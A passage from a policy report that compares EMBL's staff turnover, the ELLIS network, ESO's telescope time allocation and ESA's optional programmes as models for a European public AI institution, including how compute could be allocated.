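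EMBL also trains people it does not employ. Its 40 courses and 27 conferences drew 8,616 participants in 2025, 80% of them from member or associate member states, and 823 scientists and students came as visitors. A country with few specialists in a subject can benefit much sooner from a one-week course than from a student who may return after four years. But EMBL measures the courses by participants' ratings, which are little evidence of what people did with the training afterwards.

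The most unusual part of the system is the freedom it gives to young group leaders. EMBL's *Group leader recruitment* explains that most of them are in their first independent position. EMBL has hired people with one to seven years of experience after the PhD. It pays for the group leader, a technician, two PhD students on average and a year of postdoctoral work, which supports a team of four or five without outside grants. The group can also use shared microscopes and other facilities, and pays no central overheads. At an AI institution, a comparable offer would have to include a guaranteed amount of compute, because a young researcher who must ask a senior colleague for chips isn't independent.

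### The nine-year rule

A group leader's first contract lasts five years, and EMBL can extend it to a maximum of nine if the Scientific Advisory Committee reviews the work favourably. The limit also applies to staff who do no research. In 2026 EMBL advertised a human resources post with a three-year contract, renewable up to nine years. There are exceptions among senior leaders, such as Peer Bork, the late interim Director General, who had worked in Heidelberg for more than 30 years.

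EMBL's *Integrating European Life Sciences* (2023) puts the annual turnover of skilled staff at 20%, which implies an average stay of about five years. Turnover would be only 11% if everyone stayed until the nine-year limit, but students and postdocs leave long before then.

EMBL says that people who leave under its "enforced turnover model" take their skills to the member states and make room for new subjects. If an institution has 80 group leaders, roughly EMBL's number, and all of them leave after nine years, about nine posts fall vacant each year, or about 45 during a five-year programme. The Director General could then move more than half of the groups into new subjects without dismissing anyone. This would be valuable in AI, where a method can go out of fashion faster than a PhD can be finished.

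The drawback is that good groups close. Since a PhD takes about four years, a group leader has to stop accepting students around the fifth year, just when the council of experts has confirmed that the group is doing well. Services also suffer if the person who understands a database or a computing cluster has to leave.

### What the member states get back

EMBL knows where 6,006 of its former staff and students live. Of these, 81.5% are in member or associate member states, and 12.4% are in North America. The members' net gain is smaller than the first figure suggests, because many of these people came from the member states in the first place. In 2025, 67% of EMBL's personnel were citizens of member or associate member states. If the people who leave resemble current personnel, the members receive about 14 more people than they supplied for every hundred who leave, which would be a net gain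 of about 55 a year at roughly 400 departures. The estimate is crude, because the alumni left over several decades, during which EMBL's membership and its mix of nationalities changed.

The total also doesn't show which countries gain. A biologist who leaves Latvia for Heidelberg and then takes a job in Munich counts as a success for the member states, although Latvia has lost a biologist. EMBL tries to correct for this by helping members set up institutes on its model, with international recruitment, outside reviews and staff turnover. The largest such partnership connects four institutes in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark. In 2018 it had about 600 people and a budget of nearly €60 million. Similar partnerships started in Poland and Hungary in 2019. These institutes give scientists an attractive place to return to, although EMBL concedes that a turnover rule may be difficult to establish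 at national level. People who leave such an institute after a few years still need a university or company nearby that will hire them.

The best evidence on careers comes from *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* (Lu, Velten and colleagues, 2023), a study by a team that worked mainly at EMBL. The team searched for 2,284 people who had completed a PhD or postdoc there between 1997 and 2020. In 2021, 28% led a research group, 17% had other academic jobs such as teaching or running a facility, and 11% were postdocs. Another 14.5% did research in industry and 15% had science-related jobs outside research. Only 4% had left science, though the team could not trace 11%. The share who become group leaders has fallen over time because universities have not created enough posts for the growing number of candidates.

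Lu and colleagues also compared EMBL with universities that publish similar data. Of the people who earned a PhD between 2000 and 2005, 37% of EMBL's and 34% of Stanford's went on to lead research. Among those who finished between 2011 and 2015, who had had less time to advance, the shares were 11% and 13%. EMBL does about as well as one of the best American universities, a respectable result for an institution that replaces a fifth of its people every year. But a programme that admits one applicant in 60 would produce successful scientists even if it taught them little. Measuring what EMBL adds would require comparing its graduates with applicants who narrowly missed a place. EMBL (2026) has instead asked alumni what might have been missing had EMBL never existed, which will provide only their opinions.

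Member states can reasonably conclude that EMBL does not drain them of scientists and probably brings some in. The evidence is weaker on whether it makes those scientists better or helps the smaller members.

### The letter of April 2018

Almost 200 machine learning researchers who wanted an EMBL for AI signed an open letter, which ELLIS (2018) published on 24 April. They warned that American companies were constantly trying to recruit the top people at Europe's few leading centres. The Guardian's *Scientists plan huge European AI hub to compete with US* (2018) compared their aim with that of CERN's founders, who had wanted to reverse a similar loss of physicists after the Second World War.

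The signatories proposed a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), an intergovernmental organisation like EMBL with laboratories at the strongest academic sites in its partner countries. Each laboratory would need around €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget rising to €30 million over the first ten years. Ten laboratories would have cost €1 billion to build and €300 million a year to run, and that annual cost is not much less than EMBL spends each year today. The signatories wanted to start that same year because they considered existing funding structures too slow.

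ELLIS would choose all its own staff, with peers from other countries on the committees to prevent local favouritism, an approach similar to EMBL's common standard for hiring. EMBL's members pay into one budget that supports all six sites, whereas each ELLIS host country would pay for the laboratory on its own territory. The EU, foundations and companies would help to fund fellows and students. The plan was easier to start because no government would have to finance buildings abroad. This also removed much of the need for a treaty, since a country can pay for a laboratory at home without an international agreement.

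In June 2018 CLAIRE, another group in the AI community, published its own letter with a rival plan. It covered all areas of AI and called for a network of laboratories across Europe and a new central facility with no permanent scientific staff. Both plans spread research over several countries, as EMBL does, but only CLAIRE's kept EMBL's staff turnover, and only at the central facility. The two groups agreed to endorse each other's proposals, but governments now had two different designs to consider.

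### What ELLIS built

In December 2018 the founders formed a professional association without waiting for governments. ELLIS's *Top European Machine Learning Scientists Join Forces to Establish European Excellence Network* (2018) announced it during a meeting in Montreal. The association began with fellow programmes, each connecting researchers in several countries who work on the same topic. The idea came from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, which gave each fellow in its machine learning programme CA$30,000 a year to spend freely. ELLIS's *Call to Action*, a funding appeal of September 2020, estimated that programmes on the Canadian scale would each cost €2 million a year, or €30 million a year for fifteen.

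University of Freiburg's *ELLIS European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems* describes the PhD programme that followed, which includes joint supervision and international exchanges. ELLIS planned for every student to spend a year abroad and budgeted €10 million a year for 200 students, or €50,000 per student. The PhD programme is the part of ELLIS that most resembles EMBL, although its students belong to universities.

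The network grew fastest through its units, which are mostly groups within existing institutions. ELLIS's position paper of about 2020 required each unit to invest at least €1.5 million a year for at least five years, including €300,000 a year for shared activities such as exchanges and workshops. ELLIS (2021) lists 17 units in ten European countries and Israel, and then 30 units officially launched in September 2020. The initial units together promised more than €200 million, compared with the €127.5 million that 17 units would have committed over five years at the minimum rate. It is hard to tell how much their hosts would have spent on AI anyway. The EU added €12 million for networking.

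By late 2025 ELLIS had 16 research programmes and 43 sites in 16 countries, according to ELLIS Unit Graz's *About ELLIS*. If every site paid the minimum, ELLIS would have about €13 million a year for shared activities, compared with the €162 million that EMBL's members paid in ordinary contributions in 2025.

The ELLIS institutes come closest to the laboratories proposed in the 2018 letter. The first, in Tübingen in south-western Germany, has a €100 million endowment from the Hector Foundation (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, *Principal Investigator Positions (m/f/d) as Hector Endowed Fellows*, 2025). The gift would provide €10 million a year if spent over ten years, or €4 million a year if invested permanently at a 4% return. ELLIS had meanwhile raised its estimate of an institute's annual needs to €30–40 million, so the gift covers only part of them. The second institute, according to the University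 of Turku's *ELLIS Institute Finland opens second call for Principal Investigators*, was established in Finland in 2025. It can use LUMI, one of Europe's largest supercomputers, and has support from the Finnish government.

| | EMBL | ELLIS as proposed in 2018 | ELLIS by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty between states | Intergovernmental organisation | Association and network, no treaty |
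| Sites | Six under one management | Laboratories in the partner countries | 43 sites, mostly in existing institutions, and institutes in Germany and Finland |
| Who pays | Member states by income, plus grants and gifts | Host countries for laboratories; others for fellows and students | Host institutions, governments, donors and EU grants |
| Scientific posts | Mostly up to nine years | Permanent, after a trial period for younger staff | Depends on the employer |
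| PhD students | Train at EMBL; joint degrees with universities | University degree, with at least a year at another site | Joint supervision and exchanges |

In 2025 the Tübingen institute said that ELLIS aimed to establish a pan-European AI laboratory, but in November 2026 ELLIS still called itself a "network of excellence". ELLIS has brought leading researchers together across borders much faster than a treaty organisation could have. But it cannot move money or staff from Tübingen to Helsinki as EMBL can from Heidelberg to Rome.

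EMBL is now a partner of ELLIS, the organisation that set out to copy it. EMBL scientists helped found the ELLIS unit in Heidelberg in 2020. The two organisations signed a memorandum of understanding in January 2025, and EMBL's *New strategic partnership for AI in the sciences* (2025) lists workshops, training, joint research and exchanges of early-career scientists among the partnership's aims. ELLIS brings expertise in machine learning, and EMBL brings biological data and a working system of training. The Hector Foundation supports both organisations and has given EMBL money to recruit people for AI and expand its computing. The agreement makes sense for biology, but it does not give ELLIS a treaty or a common budget.

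### Why no treaty followed

EMBL's history suggests one reason. Its founders started with an association of scientists, the European Molecular Biology Organisation. In 1969, governments set up the European Molecular Biology Conference, a treaty body whose members could launch special projects together. The scientists proposed a laboratory, and the conference approved it in 1972. Ten member states then signed the treaty creating the laboratory, after several years of working together on molecular biology. ELLIS had an association of scientists but no equivalent of the conference, so no group of governments was responsible for answering its letter.

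ELLIS wrote in *Leading European AI scientists issue a call to action* that a laboratory on the EMBL model needed a strong commitment from national governments and coordination between them. The position paper called the route to an intergovernmental organisation "more complex" than the fellow and PhD programmes. It suggested a working group of motivated countries, but also noted that regions and private donors might move faster. Baden-Württemberg, the German state that includes Tübingen, had already reserved money for an institute. By September 2020 ELLIS was inviting countries, regions and donors to set up institutes.

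Governments also had other plans for their money. In the month of the letter, 25 European countries pledged to increase their national funding for AI research, and the Commission was preparing its own programme, as CLAIRE noted at the time. A country could spend the new money on its own universities and still join ELLIS through a unit. Cyber Valley's *Initiative to establish a European Lab for Learning & Intelligent Systems* reports that the president of the Max Planck Society, a major German research organisation, backed the letter, but he could not commit government funding.

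These explanations come largely from ELLIS and its allies, and governments may have had other reasons, such as doubts about choosing one approach to AI over the rest. The plan's financing probably mattered at least as much. Each host would pay for its own laboratory, so Baden-Württemberg and Finland could each build one without the other hosts, and a treaty became less urgent for each country where an institute opened this way.

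### Permanent posts and company pay

EMBL can let good scientists go because biology has more of them than permanent jobs. A young biologist may accept a nine-year post with secure funding, even though it must end, because the alternative is often a series of shorter contracts in someone else's group. The founders of ELLIS knew that EMBL's pay and conditions were attractive, but they expected good scientists to be harder to recruit in machine learning, which they considered "more competitive".

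They therefore proposed three changes. ELLIS would offer permanent employment, immediately for senior researchers and after a decision within four years for younger ones. It would also let people divide their time between ELLIS and a university or company, and it would pay them more. The position paper went further and asked for personal positions "guaranteed for life", because ELLIS hoped to win back people from the United States whom even a professorship at ETH Zurich could not attract. For new PhD graduates, ELLIS wanted awards worth €10 million a year across Europe to narrow the pay gap with industry.

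Shared appointments are cheaper than matching company salaries, since the company pays part of the researcher's salary. Researchers who would otherwise leave university altogether may also keep teaching in Europe. But a company that employs a researcher half-time learns early about the researcher's public work. ELLIS planned to keep joint research open for publication and to set clear rules on who owns inventions. That suits basic research, but would not protect a public institution that wants to keep some results from its competitors.

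EMBL's current pay shows the size of the difficulty. EMBL's late 2025 advertisement *Group Leader* offered at least €6,659 a month after tax, or about €80,000 a year, before a 12% deduction for social security and the addition of other benefits. This is a good academic salary, helped by the tax privileges of a treaty organisation. EMBL spends an average of about €120,000 per person per year across all its personnel, including students. Juijn and colleagues assumed €500,000 in their plan for a CERN for AI.

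Even that would not have won the most extreme contests for researchers in 2025. That June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta soon hired three researchers who had opened OpenAI's Zurich office only months earlier, after leaving Google DeepMind. One of them, Lucas Beyer, denied that they had received $100 million. Altman had an interest in portraying a rival as desperate, and such offers went to very few people. The Zurich case is still informative because the three changed employers twice within about a year without having to leave the city.

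Job security evidently matters less to such researchers than money, colleagues and compute. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. That means yearly losses of about 11%, 18% and 20%. EMBL's turnover of 20% is close to OpenAI's and Meta's, although it includes students whose contracts were always going to end. Few AI researchers would stay with one employer long enough to reach a nine-year limit.

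The limit could still hurt recruitment. A permanent job is one of the few things a public employer can offer more easily than a start-up, and it costs little in the years when people would have stayed anyway. German universities do offer permanent jobs. ELLIS's *Two Full Professorships (W3) of Machine Learning and Intelligent Systems* (2026), published in November, advertised two tenured posts in Tübingen with generous permanent funding for staff. An AI institution that offered nine years at EMBL's pay would give the same candidates less security than the university and a fraction of what companies pay. It would have to compensate with compute or the freedom to choose research topics.

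### Who gains when researchers leave

EMBL's rule is meant to spread skill among its members, and whether this would work in AI depends on where staff go when they leave. Of the people whose careers Lu and colleagues traced, 14.5% did research in industry. Suppose an AI institution had the 3,000 staff that Juijn and colleagues propose and lost 20% of them a year. At EMBL's rate, 87 of the 600 leavers would join industrial laboratories each year. If half of the leavers did so, the number would be 300.

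Counting alumni by country would hide much of this. An AI researcher in the Zurich office of an American company lives in Switzerland, so by EMBL's measure Switzerland has kept the benefit. Some of the benefit does stay. The signatories of the 2018 letter acknowledged that American laboratories in Europe attract students and train people who later found companies, but they worried that most of the companies doing leading research had owners in the United States or China. A public institution for AI should therefore record who employs its alumni as well as where they live, and report both figures to its members.

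Some departures to companies would be a success for a safety laboratory. A researcher who has spent five years learning to test models for dangerous behaviour can do a great deal of good inside the company that builds them, and because the laboratory would publish its methods, the move would not give away any secrets. Moves in the other direction would also help, since Chatham House fears that safety researchers outside the companies see too little of what happens there. EMBL's sabbatical programme, which has funded 15 long visits by senior scientists since 2023, would be a useful model for such exchanges.

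A shared computing facility would also benefit from turnover, as long as it did not lose all its experienced engineers at once. People who have run a large cluster are useful to national computing centres and universities, and their knowledge is rarely secret. ARISE already prepares EMBL's fellows for such moves.

A frontier AI programme would lose more than EMBL does when staff leave. EMBL's treaty requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available, so departing biologists take skills and experience that EMBL has little reason to keep secret. Someone who leaves a frontier programme may know which training methods worked, which failed and how the institution protects its model. Securing the model's weights cannot keep that knowledge inside the institution. If 500 staff have it and 20% of them leave and are replaced each year, 500 former staff will have it after five years.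 At 5% turnover, 125 would.

AI companies face the same risk and have tried to reduce it. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff in Britain on full pay for up to a year to stop them from immediately joining a rival. Methods age quickly, so a year's delay removes much of their value to a competitor. But at 20% annual turnover, paying every leaver for a year would add a fifth to the wage bill, and governments might object to paying scientists not to work.

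A frontier programme could limit this problem by using different contracts for different work. Students, postdocs and young group leaders could work on research that the institution intends to publish, and leave after a few years as they do at EMBL. The smaller group who train and secure the main model could have permanent posts, higher pay and a paid waiting period if they resign. EMBL already makes exceptions for a few senior scientists, but an AI institution would need many more. Its members would have to accept that some of the best people they had helped to train would not return to their home countries.

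## ESO's telescopes: building them together and dividing their use

ESO's members benefit when their astronomers get time on telescopes that no member could easily have paid for alone. Most of those astronomers never work for ESO, whereas EMBL's member states benefit when people it has trained come home. ESO's five founding countries wanted one telescope in the southern hemisphere with a mirror about three metres wide. The members now share the Very Large Telescope (VLT), a group of four separate telescopes with 8.2-metre mirrors on Paranal, a mountain in northern Chile. They also share two older telescopes at La Silla and part of ALMA, an array of 66 radio antennas on a plateau 5,000 metres above sea level.

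ESO's staff run the telescopes, and scientists at universities and institutes do most of the research. In 2025, 1,152 papers used ESO data, according to *ESO*, a talk to Canadian astronomers (Barcons, 2026). Every member takes part in every telescope programme. Barcons, then Director General, conceded that agreeing on common goals can take a long time. But shared participation lets ESO plan two decades or more ahead for a new telescope and at least three decades for operating it. Proposals for ESO's own telescopes compete on scientific merit, and members don't receive observing time in proportion to what they pay.

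### From a proposal to the archive

For more than 60 years, ESO invited proposals twice a year. ESO's *Call for Proposals for Period 117* (2025) replaced this with one call a year and let ordinary programmes request up to 200 hours. Bigger projects fall under a separate category, the Large Programme. A proposal sets out a scientific question, the objects to observe, the instrument and the hours needed. Applicants leave out their names so that reviewers don't know whose idea they are judging.

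Short requests go to other applicants for review, and longer ones go to expert panels. ESO (2025) reported that in the first yearly call, the panels judged only 30% of the 1,285 proposals, but these made up 76% of the requested time. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) describes how a panel works. Three referees grade each proposal from 1 (outstanding) to 5 (unsuitable), and ESO drops the worst-graded proposals, which make up 30% of the hours requested on each telescope. The panel then meets to discuss the rest.

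After the discussion the members grade again in secret, according to *Gender Systematics in Telescope Time Allocation at ESO* (2016). Some panels are stricter than others, so ESO rescales the grades until all panels have the same average and the same spread. In effect, it compares proposals by

(grade − panel's average grade) ÷ panel's standard deviation

Suppose lower grades are better, and a strict panel's grades average 2.6 while a generous panel's average 2.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.4. A 2.0 from the strict panel becomes −1.5, and a 1.8 from the generous panel becomes −1.0, so the proposal graded 2.0 ranks higher.

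ESO ranks the proposals for each telescope in a single list. Instrument specialists check that those likely to get time are feasible, and ESO then fills the schedule from the top of the list. A lower-ranked proposal can still get time when a higher-ranked one does not, if its targets are visible in a less popular season. According to ESO's *Forecast of Telescope Pressure*, astronomers request about ten times as many clear, dark nights in March and April as exist, while targets best seen in August or January face much less competition.

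For about 85% of the VLT's time, ESO's staff carry out the observations when the weather suits each project. Each project's astronomers receive the data and have exclusive use of them, normally for a year. After that, anyone can download them from an archive of more than five petabytes. Of the papers published in 2025, 320 used only archive data, so more than a quarter of the total needed no new telescope time, although a count of papers does not measure their importance.

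The main weakness of this procedure is that it is slow. The first yearly call closed on 23 September 2025, applicants heard the outcome on 2 February 2026, and observations began in May. An astronomer who had an idea in October 2025 would have had to wait until May 2027 to observe. ESO therefore added a Fast Track Channel for requests of up to 30 hours. Its first call closed on 15 June 2026, eleven weeks before observations were due to start in September. The Director General can also grant time outside the calls.

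### How scarce the time is

ESO received requests for about 1,970 hours in the first fast-track call and had 460 to give, a ratio of 4.3 to 1 (ESO 2026). The yearly call had a similar ratio. ESO's figures for the 2025 calls add up to about 61,800 hours requested and 14,700 scheduled, or 4.2 to 1. The ratio varied widely by telescope, with 1.1 to 1 on the New Technology Telescope at La Silla and 7.9 to 1 on the VLT's fourth telescope.

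Earlier commitments of telescope time increase competition for the remaining hours. The VLT instrument KMOS was scheduled for 1,188 hours, but surveys already under way took most of them. New requests got 112 hours, and the ratio for KMOS was 16 to 1. ESO's *La Silla Paranal Period 117 Time Allocation* (2026) therefore also gives an "effective pressure" for ordinary programmes, calculated after removing technical work and reserved time. It ranged from 6.7 to 11.5 on the VLT's four telescopes.

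These ratios are an imperfect guide to need. Applicants pay nothing and write only a few pages, so they may request more than they require. Requests to an AI facility that gave away compute would be inflated too, probably more so, because almost any machine learning experiment can use more chips.

### Applicants as referees

Merrifield and Saari proposed in *Telescope Time Without Tears* (2009) that applicants should review each other's proposals. They described a panel member with 113 proposals to assess in three weeks, and doubted that anyone could grade the first and the last by the same standard. ESO adopted the idea, known as distributed peer review, in 2022 after a trial alongside its regular panels. By then panel members had too much work, volunteers were hard to find, and applicants complained about the comments they received.

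ESO's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* requires applicants to review ten other proposals for each one they submit, or to name a colleague on the team to do it. Software matches proposals to the reviewers' declared expertise, excludes obvious conflicts of interest, and deliberately includes some non-experts. Reviewers sign a confidentiality agreement, and ESO automatically rejects the proposals of anyone who misses the deadline. The threat seems to work, since every reviewer in the first fast-track call submitted their reviews on time.

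More reviews should make the result depend less on luck. If individual grades typically differ by 0.5 from what a very large group would give, the average of three independent grades is off by about 0.29, and the average of ten by 0.16. The gain disappears if the reviewers share a prejudice, and ESO has noticed a systematic one against requests for large amounts of time.

Applicants also have a reason to mark down their rivals, but doing so at ESO is nearly pointless. About 900 proposals went to distributed review in the first yearly call. A dishonest reviewer could influence ten of them, around 1%, and would contribute only a tenth of each grade.

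There is little direct evidence that applicants judge proposals as well as committees do. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program*, published in 2014, describes a trial at another observatory in which Canadian-led teams ranked each other's proposals while the regular committee graded them separately. The two sets of results showed some correlation, but so few teams took part that each had to review all the others' proposals. Even perfect agreement would prove only that applicants judge proposals the way committees do, and Merrifield and Saari point out that there is no objectively right ranking to compare with.

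Astronomers have mixed views of the method. ALMA first awarded most of its time this way in a cycle with more than 1,000 reviewers and 1,497 proposals. In ESO's *Message from the Director General* (2025), Barcons reported significant discontent with the method at ALMA and said trust needed to be restored, but found no strong complaints about ESO's own telescopes. One likely reason is that applicants decide on 85% of the observing time at ALMA, whereas at ESO they judged only about a quarter of the requested hours. Competition for ALMA is also about twice as fierce, so more applicants would be disappointed under any method.

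### Time promised in advance

Groups of universities and institutes build many of the cameras and spectrographs on ESO's telescopes. They contribute their own staff and money, and in return ESO gives them guaranteed observing time, which they can use without competing in the open call. ESO plans to cap its contribution to the next VLT instruments at €10 million each, so the builders will have to raise the rest.

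ESO treats these promised nights as a debt. When a team uses its nights, ESO reduces the debt and records the reduction as an in-kind contribution, meaning equipment or work given in place of money. In-kind income rose from €3.8 million in 2024 to €10.8 million in 2025, mainly for this reason. This arrangement gives all members better instruments for less cash, but it also favours institutes rich enough to build them and takes good nights away from everyone else for years.

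Chile's astronomers have reserved observing time because their country hosts the telescopes, providing the mountains and the dark sky. At ALMA they receive 10% of the hours. Of the remaining 90%, ESO and the US National Science Foundation each get 37.5%, and Japan's National Institutes of Natural Sciences gets 25%. These three partners fund the observatory. The Joint ALMA Observatory's *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026) shows how this division applied to the 4,300 hours offered in the latest call.

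| Region | Hours offered | Hours requested | Requested ÷ offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1,451 | 14,753 | 10.2 |
| North America | 1,451 | 11,165 | 7.7 |
| East Asia | 968 | 7,799 | 8.1 |
| Chile | 430 | 2,233 | 5.2 |

An hour of observing time requested by astronomers in Chile was about twice as likely to be granted as one requested by astronomers in Europe. Because the shares are fixed, some European proposals must have lost to weaker ones from elsewhere. But without fixed shares, the partners might not have built ALMA, and Chile would have less reason to protect the sites. In 2025 a proposed hydrogen plant near Paranal threatened to disrupt observations with light, dust and vibration. The threat has since disappeared, but for most of that year ESO had to lobby against the plant and wait for Chile's environmental authorities to decide.

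Australia has bought access to ESO's telescopes through a ten-year partnership, which lets its astronomers compete for time on equal terms with those of member states. The partnership ends in July 2027, and Ryder (2026), in *ESO Period 118 Call for Proposals*, told Australian astronomers that the call closing in September 2026 would be their last on equal terms. ESO has no associate membership that Australia could take up instead. A country that wanted compute for a few years without joining an AI institution could make a similar deal, but it would run the same risk of losing access after its researchers had come to depend on it.

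### Paying for the Extremely Large Telescope

ESO is building the Extremely Large Telescope (ELT) near Paranal. Its main mirror is 39 metres across and consists of 798 segments. ESO expects to use the telescope for more than 30 years. Research Professional News reported that the council committed €1 billion in December 2014 to the first of two construction phases. This phase covered the structure, the dome and a set of instruments, which were enough for a working telescope. ESO postponed the parts that the telescope could initially work without.

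ESO planned to add those parts when it had more money, including contributions from Brazil, which it expected to join (according to a release republished by SciTechDaily). New members pay an entry fee, as at CERN, and the fee can help to finance a telescope. But joining requires the council's unanimous approval and ratification by the new member's parliament, and Brazil has still not joined. Because ESO had approved the telescope in stages, it could still build a useful one without Brazil's money.

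The council later approved another €127 million, partly to buy postponed components, bringing the total to €1.3 billion. The members contribute to the ELT on top of their regular contributions. ESO now gives a budget of €1.45 billion, and at the end of 2025 Barcons reported that the cost to complete the telescope and its instruments had risen by almost €90 million. The increase since 2014 is partly due to inflation and a larger scope. ESO will absorb the latest rise itself, which Barcons expected to make its budget very tight for several years. Its financing activities, including the long-term loans, brought in a net €117 million in 2025.

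The schedule has slipped more than once. ESO first planned to point the telescope at the sky at the end of 2024, according to Free Astronomy Magazine (2019). That date moved to the end of 2025, then to September 2027 because of the pandemic, and is now March 2029, according to European Spaceflight's *Giant Dome Door Fitted to Europe’s Extremely Large Telescope*. ESO (2025) blamed the latest delay on bad weather, slow technical development and equipment that failed during manufacturing. Scientific observations should start in December 2030.

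Astronomers can tolerate a delay of more than four years. The objects they want to study will still be there, and Barcons estimates that the ELT remains five to ten years ahead of the other giant telescopes. He had an interest in saying so, but rival projects do move at a similar pace. AI companies move faster, so a public AI institution could not tolerate such a delay.

Staged approval could still work for AI if the stages follow the lifetimes of the parts. In Juijn and colleagues' budget for a CERN for AI, only about a quarter of the capital cost is for buildings, cooling and power equipment. Members could commit to these first, much as ESO's did to the dome and structure, and order the chips in yearly batches once the power connection was certain. A country that joined late would then pay for new chips instead of reimbursing others for old ones. The first batch would have to be large enough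 to be useful on its own, in case a prospective member never pays, as happened with Brazil at ESO.

### Replacing nights with GPU-hours

A shared computing facility could use ESO's procedure with few changes. A facility with 20,000 GPUs available 80% of the time would have about 140 million GPU-hours a year. If it reserved 10% for the host country, 10% for teams that have built software or datasets for it, and 5% for urgent work, 105 million would remain for the open call.

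Researchers submit 800 ordinary proposals that average 400,000 GPU-hours each, or 320 million in total. Another team requests 100 million to train a frontier model. The requests total 420 million, so the call is oversubscribed by a factor of four, about as much as ESO's.

| | Frontier run approved | Frontier run refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours left for ordinary projects | 5 million | 105 million |
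| Ordinary projects approved | 12 of 800 | 262 of 800 |
| Requested ÷ available for ordinary projects | 64 | 3 |

Ranking proposals as ESO does is not a sensible way to make this choice. A frontier run ranked among the top 13 proposals takes almost all of the facility's capacity, but if it comes 14th, it no longer fits and the facility supports 250 additional projects instead. Reviewers cannot grade finely enough for so much to depend on one place in a list of 801, and ESO's experience suggests that they would be biased against the large request. Astronomers rarely face a similar problem, because the longest ordinary programme, at 200 hours, takes 1.5% of the time that ESO allocated in its first yearly call.

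Cutting every request by the same proportion would not help the frontier run. With a quarter of the requested time each year, the run would take four years, and the model would be obsolete by the time it finished. Engineers can pause a training run and resume it later from a saved copy, but each portion still needs thousands of connected chips at once. An astronomer who gets a quarter of the requested hours, by contrast, can often observe a quarter of the galaxies and still publish.

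The frontier run is more like the ELT than like an observing proposal. The council should therefore decide on it separately, give it its own budget, and reserve a fixed amount of compute for ordinary users. In this example, the run would occupy all 20,000 chips for about 260 days, so members who wanted both the run and ordinary use would have to pay for roughly twice the capacity. A current frontier model may need far more than 100 million GPU-hours, which strengthens the case for keeping such runs out of the open call.

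Merit review transfers well to an AI facility's ordinary projects. Applicants could grade each other's proposals if there were hundreds of applicants, but with only a dozen large ones, each would review most of its direct competitors. Confidentiality would also be harder to maintain, because many AI researchers work part-time for companies that could profit from an unpublished idea. ESO's *Call for Proposals for Period 118* (2026) forbids reviewers to use AI because it would breach confidentiality. An AI facility could relax this rule if it ran the model on its own machines.

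An AI institution should not copy the yearly cycle. Seven months between a deadline and the first experiment is too long when AI methods change so quickly, so the fast track would have to be the normal route. The 5% for urgent work also has a precedent at ESO, which lets astronomers interrupt the schedule for unpredictable events. In 2025, astronomers using a VLT camera found evidence that a gamma-ray burst unlike any seen before came from outside our galaxy. A safety team would need the same priority when a company releases a model with unexpected abilities.

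An AI institution could easily copy reserved shares, at least in principle. A host that supplies land and scarce electricity has a reasonable claim to some of the compute, and a team that writes a better scheduler for the chips has earned guaranteed hours. But a GPU-hour, unlike a night on the VLT, loses value as the hardware ages, so guarantees should either expire soon or provide more hours over time. ALMA's fixed percentages would also suit members who insist on compute in proportion to what they pay, though fewer of the best proposals would succeed.

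An archive like ESO's would also suit an AI institution, and could provide the kind of public data service that Hinxton provides for biology. A year of exclusive use protects an astronomer's discovery with little disadvantage to anyone else. In AI, a year could cover most of the period in which a method is useful, so a few months of exclusive use might be enough.

Some results should never enter a public archive. Nobody can do much harm with the spectrum of a galaxy, but a model trained to design proteins might help someone make a toxin, and a frontier model's weights could be worth billions to a company. ESO's reviewers judge scientific merit and leave feasibility to specialists, who examine only the proposals likely to win telescope time. The AI facility could add a safety check at that stage, when perhaps 300 of 800 proposals remain, and decide before the work begins what each team may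 release.

Governments can also rent chips instead of buying them, an option astronomers don't have with telescopes. Juijn and colleagues' budget implies a capital cost of about €61,000 per chip, including its share of buildings and connections, and €2,100 a year for energy and other operations. At 80% use, a GPU-hour would cost about €2 if everything lasted five years and €3.20 if it lasted three, excluding salaries. If cloud companies charge less than this for similar chips, a public body could buy GPU-hours from them and still run the call for proposals, the review and the archive itself.

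With rented chips, the frontier run would cost roughly €200–320 million at those prices, and 250 other projects would not have to give way to it. But the facility would depend on companies that might raise prices or restrict sensitive safety research, and confidential weights would be stored on their machines. These risks are tolerable for most academic projects. If the facility kept a modest public cluster for sensitive work and rented chips for the rest, members could change the amount they buy every year, which ESO's members cannot do once they have started a telescope.

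## ESA's mandatory and optional programmes

All ESA members take part in its mandatory programmes, which are a small part of the agency's work, and each member chooses which optional programmes to join. A government that joins ESO, by contrast, accepts its whole plan. Some governments would want to build a frontier model and others would refuse to pay for it, and ESA has been managing disagreements of this kind for fifty years.

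### Two budgets under one treaty

ESA's *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (2005) separates mandatory from optional activities in Article V. The mandatory activities are a scientific programme, which sends telescopes and probes into space, and basic services such as education, technological research and studies of future projects. All members pay for these on a scale based on each country's average national income over three years, and no member has to pay more than 25% of the total. Most other work is optional, including Earth observation, navigation, telecommunications, human spaceflight and rockets.

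The council approves the content of the mandatory activities by a majority of all members, but must agree unanimously on how much money they receive. It sets the amount for five years and replaces it with a new five-year amount after the third year. Scientists therefore always have at least two years of agreed funding while governments negotiate the next period.

The drawback is that a single government can hold down the budget for everyone. ESA (2025) describes science funding over the previous 20 years as "relatively stable". The Space Review reported that in 2022 science was due to receive only enough to keep pace with inflation. By contrast, ESA's total funding rose by 17% that year.

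### The life of an optional programme

The chair of the council sends each proposal for an optional programme to every member. A majority of all members must accept it as an ESA programme, so governments that don't intend to pay for it can still vote on it. Every member is then legally a participant unless it formally declares within three months that it is not interested.

The participants in an optional programme draw up a declaration that divides it into phases and sets a timetable, an expected total cost (the "financial envelope") and a first binding payment. Their shares follow national income unless they unanimously agree otherwise. They usually do, and each government names its own sum. Governments make these subscriptions mainly at a ministerial council, held about every three years, in several rounds with bargaining in between. They expect their companies to receive contracts in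 return.

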